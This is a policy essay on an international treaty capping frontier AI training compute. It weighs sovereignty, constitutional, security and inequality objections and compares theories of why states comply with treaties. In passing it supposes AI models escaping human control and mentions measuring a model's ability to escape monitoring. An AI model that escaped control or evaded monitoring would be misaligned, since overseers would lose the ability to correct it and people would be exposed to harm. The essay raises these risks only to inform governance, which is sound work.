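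A better reply starts from Kratsios's own principle that people should have a say over what governs their lives, which seems to include some say over risks from abroad. People in Ghana or Poland don't elect Congress, but an American model that escapes or helps a terrorist could hurt them badly. Americans face risks from abroad too. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, responding to an earlier speech by Kratsios, points out that fiercely guarding sovereignty would not protect the United States from a pandemic that someone abroad had engineered with AI.

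International law already limits sovereignty when activity in one state harms another. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that Canada was responsible for a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. It held that no state has the right to let its territory be a source of serious injury to another. However, the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and a compute cap would stop training runs that have not injured anyone. The case therefore supports a general duty to prevent harm better than it supports any particular threshold. It also offers little guidance on who should decide. A council of the United States and China, for example, would give Ghanaians no vote.

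Another reply is that sovereignty itself has changed. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, quotes the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who wrote that most states can realise their sovereignty only by taking part in international regimes (standing sets of rules and the bodies that run them). This is plausible for a small country, which would get neither chips nor influence by staying outside an AI agreement. It is less plausible for the United States, which designs the chips and has stayed out of the Law of the Sea convention for three decades without becoming an outcast. And even a small state can belong to hundreds of regimes and still refuse to join another.

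In *Trump's science and tech man lays out White House's global AI strategy*, an interview with Ratna, the White House official Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as infrastructure, data, models and policies "within national borders and under national control". He recommends achieving this by buying American technology. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he urged countries to aim for strategic autonomy rather than full self-sufficiency. On this view, a country can remain sovereign while depending on a foreign supplier, but not on a foreign regulator. However, a country whose hospitals run on American chips and models depends on Washington's export rules, over which its voters have no say. The two kinds of dependence do differ, because a buyer can change suppliers, though there are few alternatives for the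 best chips.

Kratsios also warned in New Delhi that regulation in the name of safety could centralise power and lead to "tyrannical control", according to SITA's *Washington odmieta globálne riadenie umelej inteligencie, varuje pred „byrokratickou kontrolou"*. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their draft agreement, which would centralise AI hardware and track researchers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, but this argument only persuades people who expect superintelligence soon.

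### Constitutional limits

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) raise a legal problem for the United States in particular. They argue that a limit on what AI systems can do may also limit speech and access to knowledge. The First Amendment protects Americans from their government's attempts to impose such limits. Other countries might therefore use a treaty to press the United States into surrendering some of that protection in advance.

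A treaty cannot surrender First Amendment rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), which concerned the military trials of American servicemen's wives overseas, a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. If part of an AI treaty violated the First Amendment, American courts would refuse to apply that part. The United States would then be in breach of the treaty, so the risk is greater for the other parties than for American speakers.

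A compute cap also probably does not restrict speech in the relevant way. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, so developers could at least bring a case. But a cap on operations applies regardless of the model's content. Courts are more lenient towards such rules than towards rules that single out a subject, though no court has yet ruled on a compute cap.

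The research restrictions are much more legally vulnerable. Scher and colleagues would forbid parties to assist prohibited research in any way, including by teaching or publishing it, which would restrict speech based on its subject. Their main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The US government relied on this doctrine, known as "born secret", when it sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still open. It matters a great deal to their proposal because the cap would not hold for long without the research ban.

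Delegating decisions to an international body raises a separate constitutional problem, which McBride and Thierer do not discuss. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, meet to decide how much of a banned pesticide farmers may still use. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that American courts cannot enforce such decisions as law. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, which might well be unconstitutional.

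The same reasoning would probably let an American company ignore a compute threshold that the head of the technical body had lowered overnight. The company would have to obey only once Congress or a federal agency had adopted the change. Congress could mostly solve this by ordering an agency in advance to adopt such changes very quickly, since an emergency change may last only thirty days.

### Security

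The security objection needs stronger premises than the others:

1. The country with the best AI will dominate the rest.
2. Rivals will break a limit if they can, and inspectors will not reliably catch them.
3. A state that obeys while its rivals cheat may never recover.
4. So no state should let an outside body decide whether it may build frontier AI.

Trump stated the first premise at the General Assembly in September, when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If he is right, each state has a strong reason both to leave its own developers unrestricted and to want its rivals under a cap. Staying out of a treaty would also leave a state's survival partly dependent on what happens in a rival's laboratories, which it doesn't control.

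McBride and Thierer defend the second premise by arguing that nations cheat when their security is at stake and that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". "Never" is too strong, because under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and let American inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for years. The treaty is only a partial precedent for AI, since an inspector at a factory gate cannot see a trained model leave.

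McBride and Thierer have a better point about access. Nuclear weapons need rare components that inspectors can look for, whereas checking an AI system probably requires deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which they think states are very unlikely to grant. Scher and colleagues' draft requires this access but adds safeguards, such as access logs and a ban on inspectors taking storage devices out of the building.

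Industry has defeated inspections before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies have become somewhat more open to outside evaluators since McBride and Thierer wrote, but an evaluator they have agreed to is very different from a Chinese government inspector.

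Whether a cheated state could recover depends on its lead and on how long the cheating lasts. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the United States stops at the cap while China secretly continues at its usual pace. The United States would still be five months ahead if inspectors caught China after two months, but five months behind if they took a year.

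Real progress would be less regular, but the example shows why the reply to this objection has to include both fast detection of violations and a right to stop complying when others stop. Krasner calls this kind of agreement a contract because each ruler gives up some autonomy only if the others keep their side.

How much of this risk a government will tolerate depends on how dangerous it thinks frontier AI is. Finke argues that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they took nuclear war seriously. (President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at a third or more.) He concedes that unless states have hardware that lets them halt one another's training, a great power's main reason to obey an AI limit would be to protect its reputation.

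McBride and Thierer find the catastrophic risks unconvincing, so they think the United States would give up a large advantage for very little. Someone who expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone has much less to lose from a rival's cheating, because winning the race would be fatal too. This disagreement seems to matter more to the security objection than sovereignty does.

### Inequality

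Countries without a lead in AI complain instead that a limit would make the present ranking permanent. Today's AI powers built their models when there was no limit, and a cap would let them keep those models while stopping others from building the same. On this view, no country should have to accept a rule that locks in another country's advantage.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the precedent that makes this persuasive. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other state that joins must forgo nuclear weapons. India never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The treaty requires inspections only for the members that forgo nuclear weapons. This also weakens Finke's example, because the countries that feared nuclear war enough to build the inspection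 system mostly exempted themselves from it.

Nobody has yet made the complaint in quite this form about a compute cap. dpa-AFX reported that Fu Cong told the Security Council AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, but he was criticizing American dominance and exclusive technology blocs. In the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah writes that most African countries use frontier models without producing them, and may suffer more than their share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. He wants stronger international rules, including tested ways to suspend a dangerous system. He objects to a system that the largest powers and companies design by themselves, and asks for a formal voice for countries without frontier labs.

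A cap could lock in the leaders' advantage. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a country that had already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could go on using it, while a newcomer could legally train with only a hundredth of that. The newcomer might make up the difference with better algorithms, but the draft restricts the research that would produce them. The cap would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Trump could therefore have a fair complaint about the cap, as could the poorer countries it would keep from catching up.

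A compute cap would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because it would restrict the leading AI states from the first day and hold them to the same limit as everyone else. The treaty set no ceiling on the nuclear powers' arsenals, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

The voting rules are harder to defend, because a council of two with vetoes creates two classes of state, just as the 1967 cutoff did. Drafters could fix this with a wider council, such as the 15-member one in the draft from If Anyone Builds It. They could also give members a right to use the leaders' existing models. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as an inducement to join, but their draft lets a model's owner refuse other parties access. Votes and access would meet most of Ohemeng-Boamah's requests, but they would not satisfy a country that wants to build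 frontier models itself.

### Inspectors in laboratories, or a certifier of regulators

An international body could check national regulators, rather than send inspectors into laboratories, and certify the regulators that enforce the agreed standard, as Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed. Slaughter favours a related approach to global problems in general, in which networks of national officials cooperate and help one another govern better at home.

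Suppose the company in Ruritania plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the cap. Under laboratory inspection, the company hands over its code and data, and an American and a Chinese official come to the site and decide whether the run may start. Under certification, the company applies to Ruritania's own regulator, and no foreign official enters the laboratory or orders a halt. International auditors visit the regulator once a year to check that it has enough staff, the power to enter sites, and a record of refusing runs that it should refuse. If the regulator falls short, Ruritania loses its certificate, and other states may stop selling it chips.

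Certification answers most of the self-government objection, because Ruritania's parliament writes the law and voters can remove the ministers who apply it. Ruritanians would still live under a standard that foreigners helped set, under threat of losing their chips, but the same is true of many trade rules. With foreign inspectors on site, most of the objection still applies to Ruritania. Part of it also applies to the United States, because the Chinese inspector has the power to refuse.

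Certification nearly eliminates the constitutional objection about delegation, because an American agency makes every decision that binds an American company. It leaves the free-speech objection to a research ban unchanged, because Congress would have to impose the ban no matter who checks compliance.

Foreign inspectors also need access to private buildings. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required a warrant if an owner refuses entry and allowed the president to block any inspection that might threaten national security. A similar national security exemption for AI laboratories would be easy to invoke, and if China copied it, the inspections would be of little use to either side.

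Certification does worse on security because a government that wants to cheat can tell its regulator to help, and auditors will still find the regulator well staffed and its records in order. On-site inspectors are much more likely to notice thousands of undeclared chips, but they may also learn things that the company and its government want to keep secret. A state should therefore prefer inspectors if it mainly fears cheating by its rivals and certification if it mainly fears espionage, though the United States and China each have reason to fear both.

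The cap is the same under both arrangements, so neither removes the complaint that it freezes the ranking. Certification spares Ruritania the American and Chinese officials, but it is unfair in another way. Ohemeng-Boamah notes that regulatory capacity varies widely between countries, so a poor country might lose its chips because it could not afford a good regulator. He also asks for money for training and staff, which would reduce this problem.

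A treaty could begin with certification and add inspectors later. The International Atomic Energy Agency developed slowly in this way, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that its model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded. The paper accordingly leaves trial inspections of data centres to the fifth phase of its plan. Delaying inspections would make it easier for states to join, but the check on cheating would be weakest in the early years, when states had the least reason to trust one another. A thirteen-year wait for inspectors is far too long if a rival is only seven months behind.

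## Compliance: why states keep or break their commitments

Choosing between inspectors and certified regulators requires a guess about why states break treaties. If governments mostly fail to comply because their regulators are weak, money and training would solve much of the problem, but if they cheat because they gain from it, a cap needs inspectors and penalties. Political scientists and international lawyers have argued about this since the early 1990s, mostly with evidence from trade, arms control and the environment. That evidence applies least well to AI where a violation could bring a lasting military or commercial lead.

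### Perfect compliance that changes nothing

In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) distinguishes compliance from implementation, which means putting a commitment into practice by passing laws, setting up institutions and enforcing rules. A state can comply without implementing anything if a treaty requires only what the state already does. Effectiveness is the change a rule causes, and depth is the change it requires.

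Whaling is a standard example. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, the total quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Raustiala writes that compliance was nearly perfect because the quotas codified what whalers were already doing. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that the quotas were also too high, and the whale population crashed. The compliance record was also partly false, as evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have far exceeded its quotas.

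States can also comply by accident. When the Soviet economy collapsed, the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their industries produced less and so polluted less.

Low compliance does not prove that a treaty is failing. Suppose ten states each plan one training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all ten obey a cap of 10²⁶, compliance is 100% but the treaty has changed nothing. If seven obey a cap of 10²⁴ and three ignore it, compliance is only 70%, but the treaty has prevented seven large runs. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the cap. Preventing seven runs would considerably slow the spread of powerful models, but it would do little to satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent even one superintelligence.

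### Breaches as a management problem

Chayes and Chayes assume, without claiming to have proved it, that states tend to keep their treaties. They think the cynical view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is also an assumption, because nobody has a sensible way to measure compliance. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. A compute cap would have the same problem. If the two leading AI states exceeded it and 190 states with no frontier developer never did, the compliance rate would be 99%.

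They expect compliance largely because of how governments work. Officials don't have time to keep reassessing whether each treaty is worth following, so they follow the rule, and a colleague who wants to break it openly has to persuade everyone else. The treaty also usually suits the state fairly well, because the state's own agencies helped write it. Before the talks on the ozone layer, for instance, the US State Department had to clear its position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other offices.

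The people who negotiate a treaty often have to run it as well. In the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), many of the officials at its meetings had drafted the rules, and a violation would have embarrassed them personally. Staff from national AI safety institutes could have a similar personal stake in compliance if they wrote the technical parts of a cap and then worked in the body that applied it.

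On this account, which political scientists call the managerial theory, most breaches are not deliberate. They happen because the treaty is ambiguous, because a state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or because the social and economic changes it requires take time and are partly outside the government's control. The remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes think sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

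States could disagree in good faith about many aspects of a compute cap. If a company trained one model just under the cap and used it to write training data for another, for example, states might dispute whether the two runs count as one. Chips can also do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and low-precision operations take less hardware, so a treaty that counted all operations equally would favour some training methods over others. Lack of capacity would also affect compliance, since many states have never regulated a data centre for this purpose. Delays would matter from the start under Scher and colleagues' draft, which sets a 120-day deadline for declaring chips.

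The managerial theory fits the purpose of an AI cap less well. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of overall compliance, which depends on the interests it protects. A fishing treaty can still work despite some overfishing, but if one illegal model could cause a catastrophe, the acceptable number of violations might be zero, and consultation after a violation would be too late.

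### Why deeper agreements need more enforcement

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states generally comply with treaties, but think this is because states mostly sign treaties that are easy to obey.

They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either district, and decides rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. In the same way, a high rate of compliance with the treaties states have chosen is weak evidence of whether they would comply with a much harder one.

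Treaties that demand more of states are harder to sustain because states can gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. Each can deter the other by threatening to abandon the agreement for some number of periods. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. The deepest sustainable cut, 37.19%, requires a threat to end cooperation permanently. For any deeper cut, the gain from cheating outweighs even permanent punishment.

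These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a 5% interest rate, and do not apply to AI. But a compute cap could show the same pattern, in which a threat strong enough to protect a mild limit can fail completely when the parties tighten that limit.

In the model, a punishment deters a violation only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained. The harm to others is irrelevant for deterrence, even if it seems a fairer basis for the penalty. An illegal training run that harmed nobody would still need a heavy penalty if it gave the state a big advantage.

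Arms control somewhat supports the theory. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at existing levels, when the United States had none under construction. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Because these agreements required little restraint, they needed little enforcement. The US-China channel for reporting AI incidents is similarly shallow. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that such emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground available. Even if both governments used the channel faithfully for years, that would be almost no evidence of whether they would obey a cap.

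Trade agreements are better evidence because their depth and enforcement increased together. Under GATT, the losing side in a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member agrees to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe states would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement.

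They also dispute that most breaches are innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20% heavier than its announced size, which ambiguity cannot explain. Ambiguity is a more plausible explanation for the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga, which were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, because the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for defences against air and submarine attack.

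The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is difficult for the enforcement theory to explain because it eliminated a whole class of missiles without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the deep arms agreements of that period reflected the collapse of the Soviet system, so they may have required less of Moscow than they seemed to. That is plausible for the treaties of 1990 and 1991, but less convincing for one signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. A government that has changed its mind about the danger can evidently accept a deep limit without much threat of punishment, but one case is weak support for expecting the same with AI.

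### When a violation pays

The logic of enforcement fits into one inequality. Let G be what a state gains by violating the cap, p the probability that other states detect the violation, and L what the violator loses if they do. A state that cares only about the expected result will violate the cap when:

G > p × L

In the Ruritania example, a loose cap would make the leading company trim its plans only slightly, so a violation is worth $2 billion to the government (all figures are invented). Inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, which would cost Ruritania $10 billion in lost trade and access to chips. The expected loss of $5 billion exceeds the gain, so Ruritania complies.

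Under a tight cap, the company must give up its entire next generation of models, so a violation is worth $40 billion. The tighter agreement is also worth more to Ruritania, so suppose getting caught now costs $20 billion. With the same inspectors, the expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the gain, so Ruritania cheats.

| | Gain from violation (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Loss if detected (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Result |
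|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cap | $2 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion | Complies |
| Tight cap | $40 billion | 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | Violates |
| Tight cap, perfect detection | $40 billion | 100% | $20 billion | $20 billion | Violates |
| Tight cap, heavier penalty | $40 billion | 50% | More than $80 billion | More than $40 billion | Complies |

In the third row, even perfect detection fails to deter Ruritania, but that result depends on Ruritania finishing the model and keeping it. Chayes and Chayes, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, argue that likely discovery can deter a state without sanctions, because it lowers the expected benefit of cheating. If inspectors always stop the run before the model is useful, Ruritania gets the $40 billion only when they miss the violation. Cheating then pays only if (1 − p) × G > p × L. With the tight cap's numbers,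 catching more than two violations in three is enough to deter it. The timing of detection may therefore matter as much as the penalty.

G is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and governments will disagree about it. If Trump is right that whoever wins superintelligence wins, G is enormous and no realistic penalty can match it. If a government thinks an illegal run might destroy its own country, G is negative and that government needs no deterrent. Downs and colleagues accept that states can keep agreements without much enforcement when nobody gains from cheating. So how much enforcement a deep cap needs depends partly on how dangerous governments believe frontier AI is.

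China's gain from secretly exceeding a cap may also be smaller than its recent pace of progress suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models and use methods that American labs have already tested. If the American labs stopped at a cap, a Chinese lab that secretly continued would have less to copy. It could still overtake them, but probably later than a projection of its past progress implies.

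### How deep would a cap at 10²⁶ be?

Whether a cap is loose or tight depends on what developers would have done without it, and outsiders have been guessing wrongly about that. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations in training.

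A cap at 10²⁶ would therefore have restricted few of these models. For most of them, the United States would have complied without passing a law or refusing a permit, much as the whaling states complied with their quotas. The 10²⁴ cap in Scher and colleagues' draft is a hundred times lower and would require far greater changes in behavior.

Better algorithms meant that many of Anthropic's releases could stay below a cap of 10²⁶, which a negotiator could easily have failed to foresee. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ model but said that future models would be much bigger. Someone who read that in March 2025 might reasonably have expected the cap to bind most of the company's releases by the end of 2026.

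But the depth of a cap also depends on which models it forbids. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves open that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also guessed that the company's next big model, whose training it has delayed until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If so, a 10²⁶ cap would allow most releases and forbid the most powerful one, which is arguably what a well-designed cap should do.

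Efficient training weakens the cap in other ways, though. Another reply to backslashN argued that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. A violator that needs fewer chips is harder to find, so p falls. It may also end up with a frontier model, so G rises. Both changes make cheating more attractive without any change to the treaty's text.

Anthropic's proposals have moved towards a lower threshold for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ FLOPs, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Its support for the lower threshold is a mild sign of good faith. But a threshold for regulation lets the company keep training,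 so this support is only weak evidence of how it would react to a cap at the same number.

What a limit measures matters as well as the number it sets. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs pace themselves with common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan replied that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

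A state can comply fully with a limit that fails to restrain the most capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data and the tests were not uniform, so small differences mean little. Still, a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

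Anthropic proposes combining several measures instead of relying on a count of computing operations. These include a model's final capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and how far AI is developing its own successors. They relate more directly to the danger but are also vaguer, and Chayes and Chayes identify vagueness as one cause of breaches. Drafters would have to choose between a clear rule that can become outdated as developers advance and a better-targeted rule that governments can dispute.

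### Reputation

Part of L is lost trust. Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) argues that a state that breaks a treaty makes others doubt its promises, so they offer it worse terms or demand more safeguards next time. The violator suffers this loss even if nobody imposes a sanction. L also includes losses from reciprocity, when the other parties stop complying, and from retaliation, when they punish the violator at some loss to themselves.

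Chayes and Chayes describe a similar reaction with the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, the United States would have made a suitable military or political response to a large Soviet missile defence. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and jeopardised cooperation for a long time. A compute cap would change the meaning of a large training run in the same way. Training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is a business decision today, but under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it would break a promise to every other party.

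Reputation should work best on states that need many future agreements and have little power to insist on them. A small country that depends on foreign chips would think hard before cheating. The United States and China can each break a promise and still find partners, because other governments have to deal with them anyway. Guzman recognised in a 2002 article that reputation matters least when the stakes are highest, and gave arms agreements as an example. Reputation is therefore less likely to keep states within a cap on frontier AI if they see AI development as a contest for military superiority.

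A bad reputation may also be limited to one issue. A country that broke limits on AI could still have a good record of repaying its debts, and lenders would care more about that record. A government can also protect its reputation by blaming the AI company, especially if outsiders cannot tell whether officials helped.

The leading AI states could damage their reputations without exceeding the cap if they broke promises to share AI's benefits. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of such promises among the likely hurdles for agreements on advanced AI. If poorer countries joined in exchange for access to American models and the United States later cut them off, they would have less reason to keep inspecting their own data centres. The agreement would start to break down as they responded by neglecting their own commitments.

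The reputation theory predicts that a state will cheat when the gain is unusually large, and that it will prefer a secret or arguable violation to an obvious one. It gives drafters a reason to write clear rules even when they cannot agree on penalties, because a clear breach does more damage to the violator's reputation.

### When the cap becomes domestic law

A government may also obey a treaty because the rule has become part of its own legal system. Harold Koh set out this theory in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). Governments, courts, companies and campaigners deal with one another over a rule and argue about what it means. Over time, the agreed meaning enters statutes, court decisions and official routines, a step Koh calls internalisation. An official who follows the rule is then obeying domestic law and may not think about the treaty.

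If Congress made it a crime to train a model above the cap, an AI company's lawyers would refuse to approve an illegal run, and its cloud provider would refuse to host one. A president who wanted to allow the run would have to get Congress to change the law or order prosecutors to ignore it. An executive order, like Biden's short-lived reporting rule, would protect the cap much less.

Internalisation needs time and courts that can rule against the government. China could pass a statute as strict as an American one, and its companies would probably obey it, but the party leadership could make an exception without a court overruling it. American negotiators might therefore complain that the same treaty bound their side more tightly. Time is a problem for both countries because courts and agencies can take years to settle what a rule means, while frontier models change several times a year.

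Downs and colleagues claim some of the same evidence for their own theory. They treat the entry of European Community law into members' domestic law as a form of enforcement because it strengthened the power to monitor and punish violations. The dispute is partly about labels, but Koh also expects officials to accept the rule as their own. If Koh is right, they should keep obeying even when the risk of punishment falls.

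In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (September 2026), Koh and Walton argue that tech leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

Koh also belongs to a group of lawyers who have tried to make progress without waiting for a treaty. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes how they founded the Oxford Process during the COVID-19 pandemic, when other efforts to develop norms for cyberspace had stalled. They wrote statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, including those that affect health care, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 leaders in the field signed each statement, and the group plans to address AI as well.

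On Koh's theory, such statements could start internalisation early by giving government lawyers and judges an interpretation to argue over. They should work best for duties that states already have. For example, the Trail smelter ruling supports a duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, and lawyers could argue that this duty applies when a company's AI agent attacks foreign hospitals. But no existing rule sets a cap like 10²⁴ FLOP, so states would still have to agree on one.

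### Domestic groups that want the treaty obeyed

Governments also face pressure from their own citizens. Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that a ratified human-rights treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue and help them to organise. Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) argues more generally that a government weighs the groups that gain from compliance against the groups that lose. Each group's influence depends on its electoral leverage and on how well it can tell what the government is doing.

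Human-rights treaties have an advantage here, because people who have suffered torture or discrimination usually know it and have a strong reason to act. A compute cap protects people from a disaster that may never happen. The AI companies would lose visible amounts of money and can afford lobbyists, while most members of the public would gain a reduction in risk that they could not observe. On Dai's account, it seems the companies would usually win such a contest.

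The companies might be divided, however. A developer that obeyed the cap would have a strong reason to report a domestic competitor that did not. Smaller developers that could not afford a huge training run would lose little from the cap and might welcome limits on the leaders. Polls show that the public is worried about AI too. If voters came to blame AI for a serious accident, tolerating a violation might do a president more political harm than stopping it.

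Voters can hardly punish a government for allowing an illegal training run if even specialists cannot tell how large the run was. AI labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. IT之家 reports that McCandlish conceded to readers that publishing Anthropic's figures had a commercial cost. Before the figures were published, outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. A public register of big training runs would help campaigners more than another poll showing public concern.

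Domestic pressure to comply would work unevenly between the United States and China, the two leading AI states. American campaigners can sue, publish leaks and try to vote senators out. Chinese citizens cannot vote out their leaders, although companies and ministries can still press their interests in private. Simmons found that human-rights treaties had the largest effects in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm autocracies, so this evidence is of little use for predicting how the United States or China would respond.

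### What would tell the theories apart

The theories overlap, and a government could have several of these motives at once. But they predict different patterns of violation and imply different remedies.

| Theory | Where violations should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial | Where rules are unclear or regulators are weak | Clearer definitions, staff and money |
| Enforcement | Where a state has most to gain, especially after the cap tightens | Earlier detection and larger losses for violators |
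| Reputation | Where the prize is large or the state needs few future agreements | Clear rules and publicity for breaches |
| Internalisation | Where no domestic law or independent court supports the cap | Statutes and courts that apply them |
| Domestic groups | Where supporters of the cap lack votes or information | Public data and a right to sue |

Tightening an existing cap would be a good test of the enforcement and managerial theories. The parties could lower the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ and leave the definitions, inspectors and penalties unchanged. If the leading AI states then began to cheat, even though the rules were as clear and the regulators as strong as before, the enforcement theory would look right. If violations appeared mainly in countries that suddenly had to supervise many more data centres, the managerial theory would explain them better.

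Clarifying a disputed rule would also help show whether confusion caused a violation. If a company had been exceeding the cap because it misunderstood how to count operations, it should stop once the technical body explained the rule. If it promptly found another loophole and its government defended that one as well, confusion was probably not the cause.

A change of government could test Koh's theory of internalisation. If a new president disliked the cap but kept enforcing it because a statute required it, that would fit the theory. The evidence would be stronger if the risk of foreign punishment had fallen at the same time, since otherwise fear of losing trade would also explain the behaviour. Researchers could test Dai's theory by comparing enforcement in similar democracies before and after they published their training registers.

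Only a few states have frontier developers, and two of them matter far more than the rest. Even a clear violation by one of those two would be a single case with several possible causes. There would be more evidence about companies. If many developers trained models just below a legal threshold and few just above it, that would suggest the threshold was changing their plans. A smooth spread across the threshold would suggest that the rule was shallow, meaning that it required little change in behavior. Researchers could look for such a cluster now around the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations if developers published how much compute they use.

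## What studies of past treaties show

Nobody can test these predictions on an AI cap until one exists, but researchers have spent about 25 years studying the effects of older treaties. Most studies compare states that joined a treaty with states that stayed out, or the same states before and after they joined. The results vary widely with the subject of the treaty, and much of the debate is about whether such comparisons measure a treaty's effect at all.

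### The largest review

The broadest review is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They screened 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

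Poirier and Hoffman, two members of the team, report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only adjustable treaty feature associated with better results. Examples of enforcement include financial sanctions and expulsion from the treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

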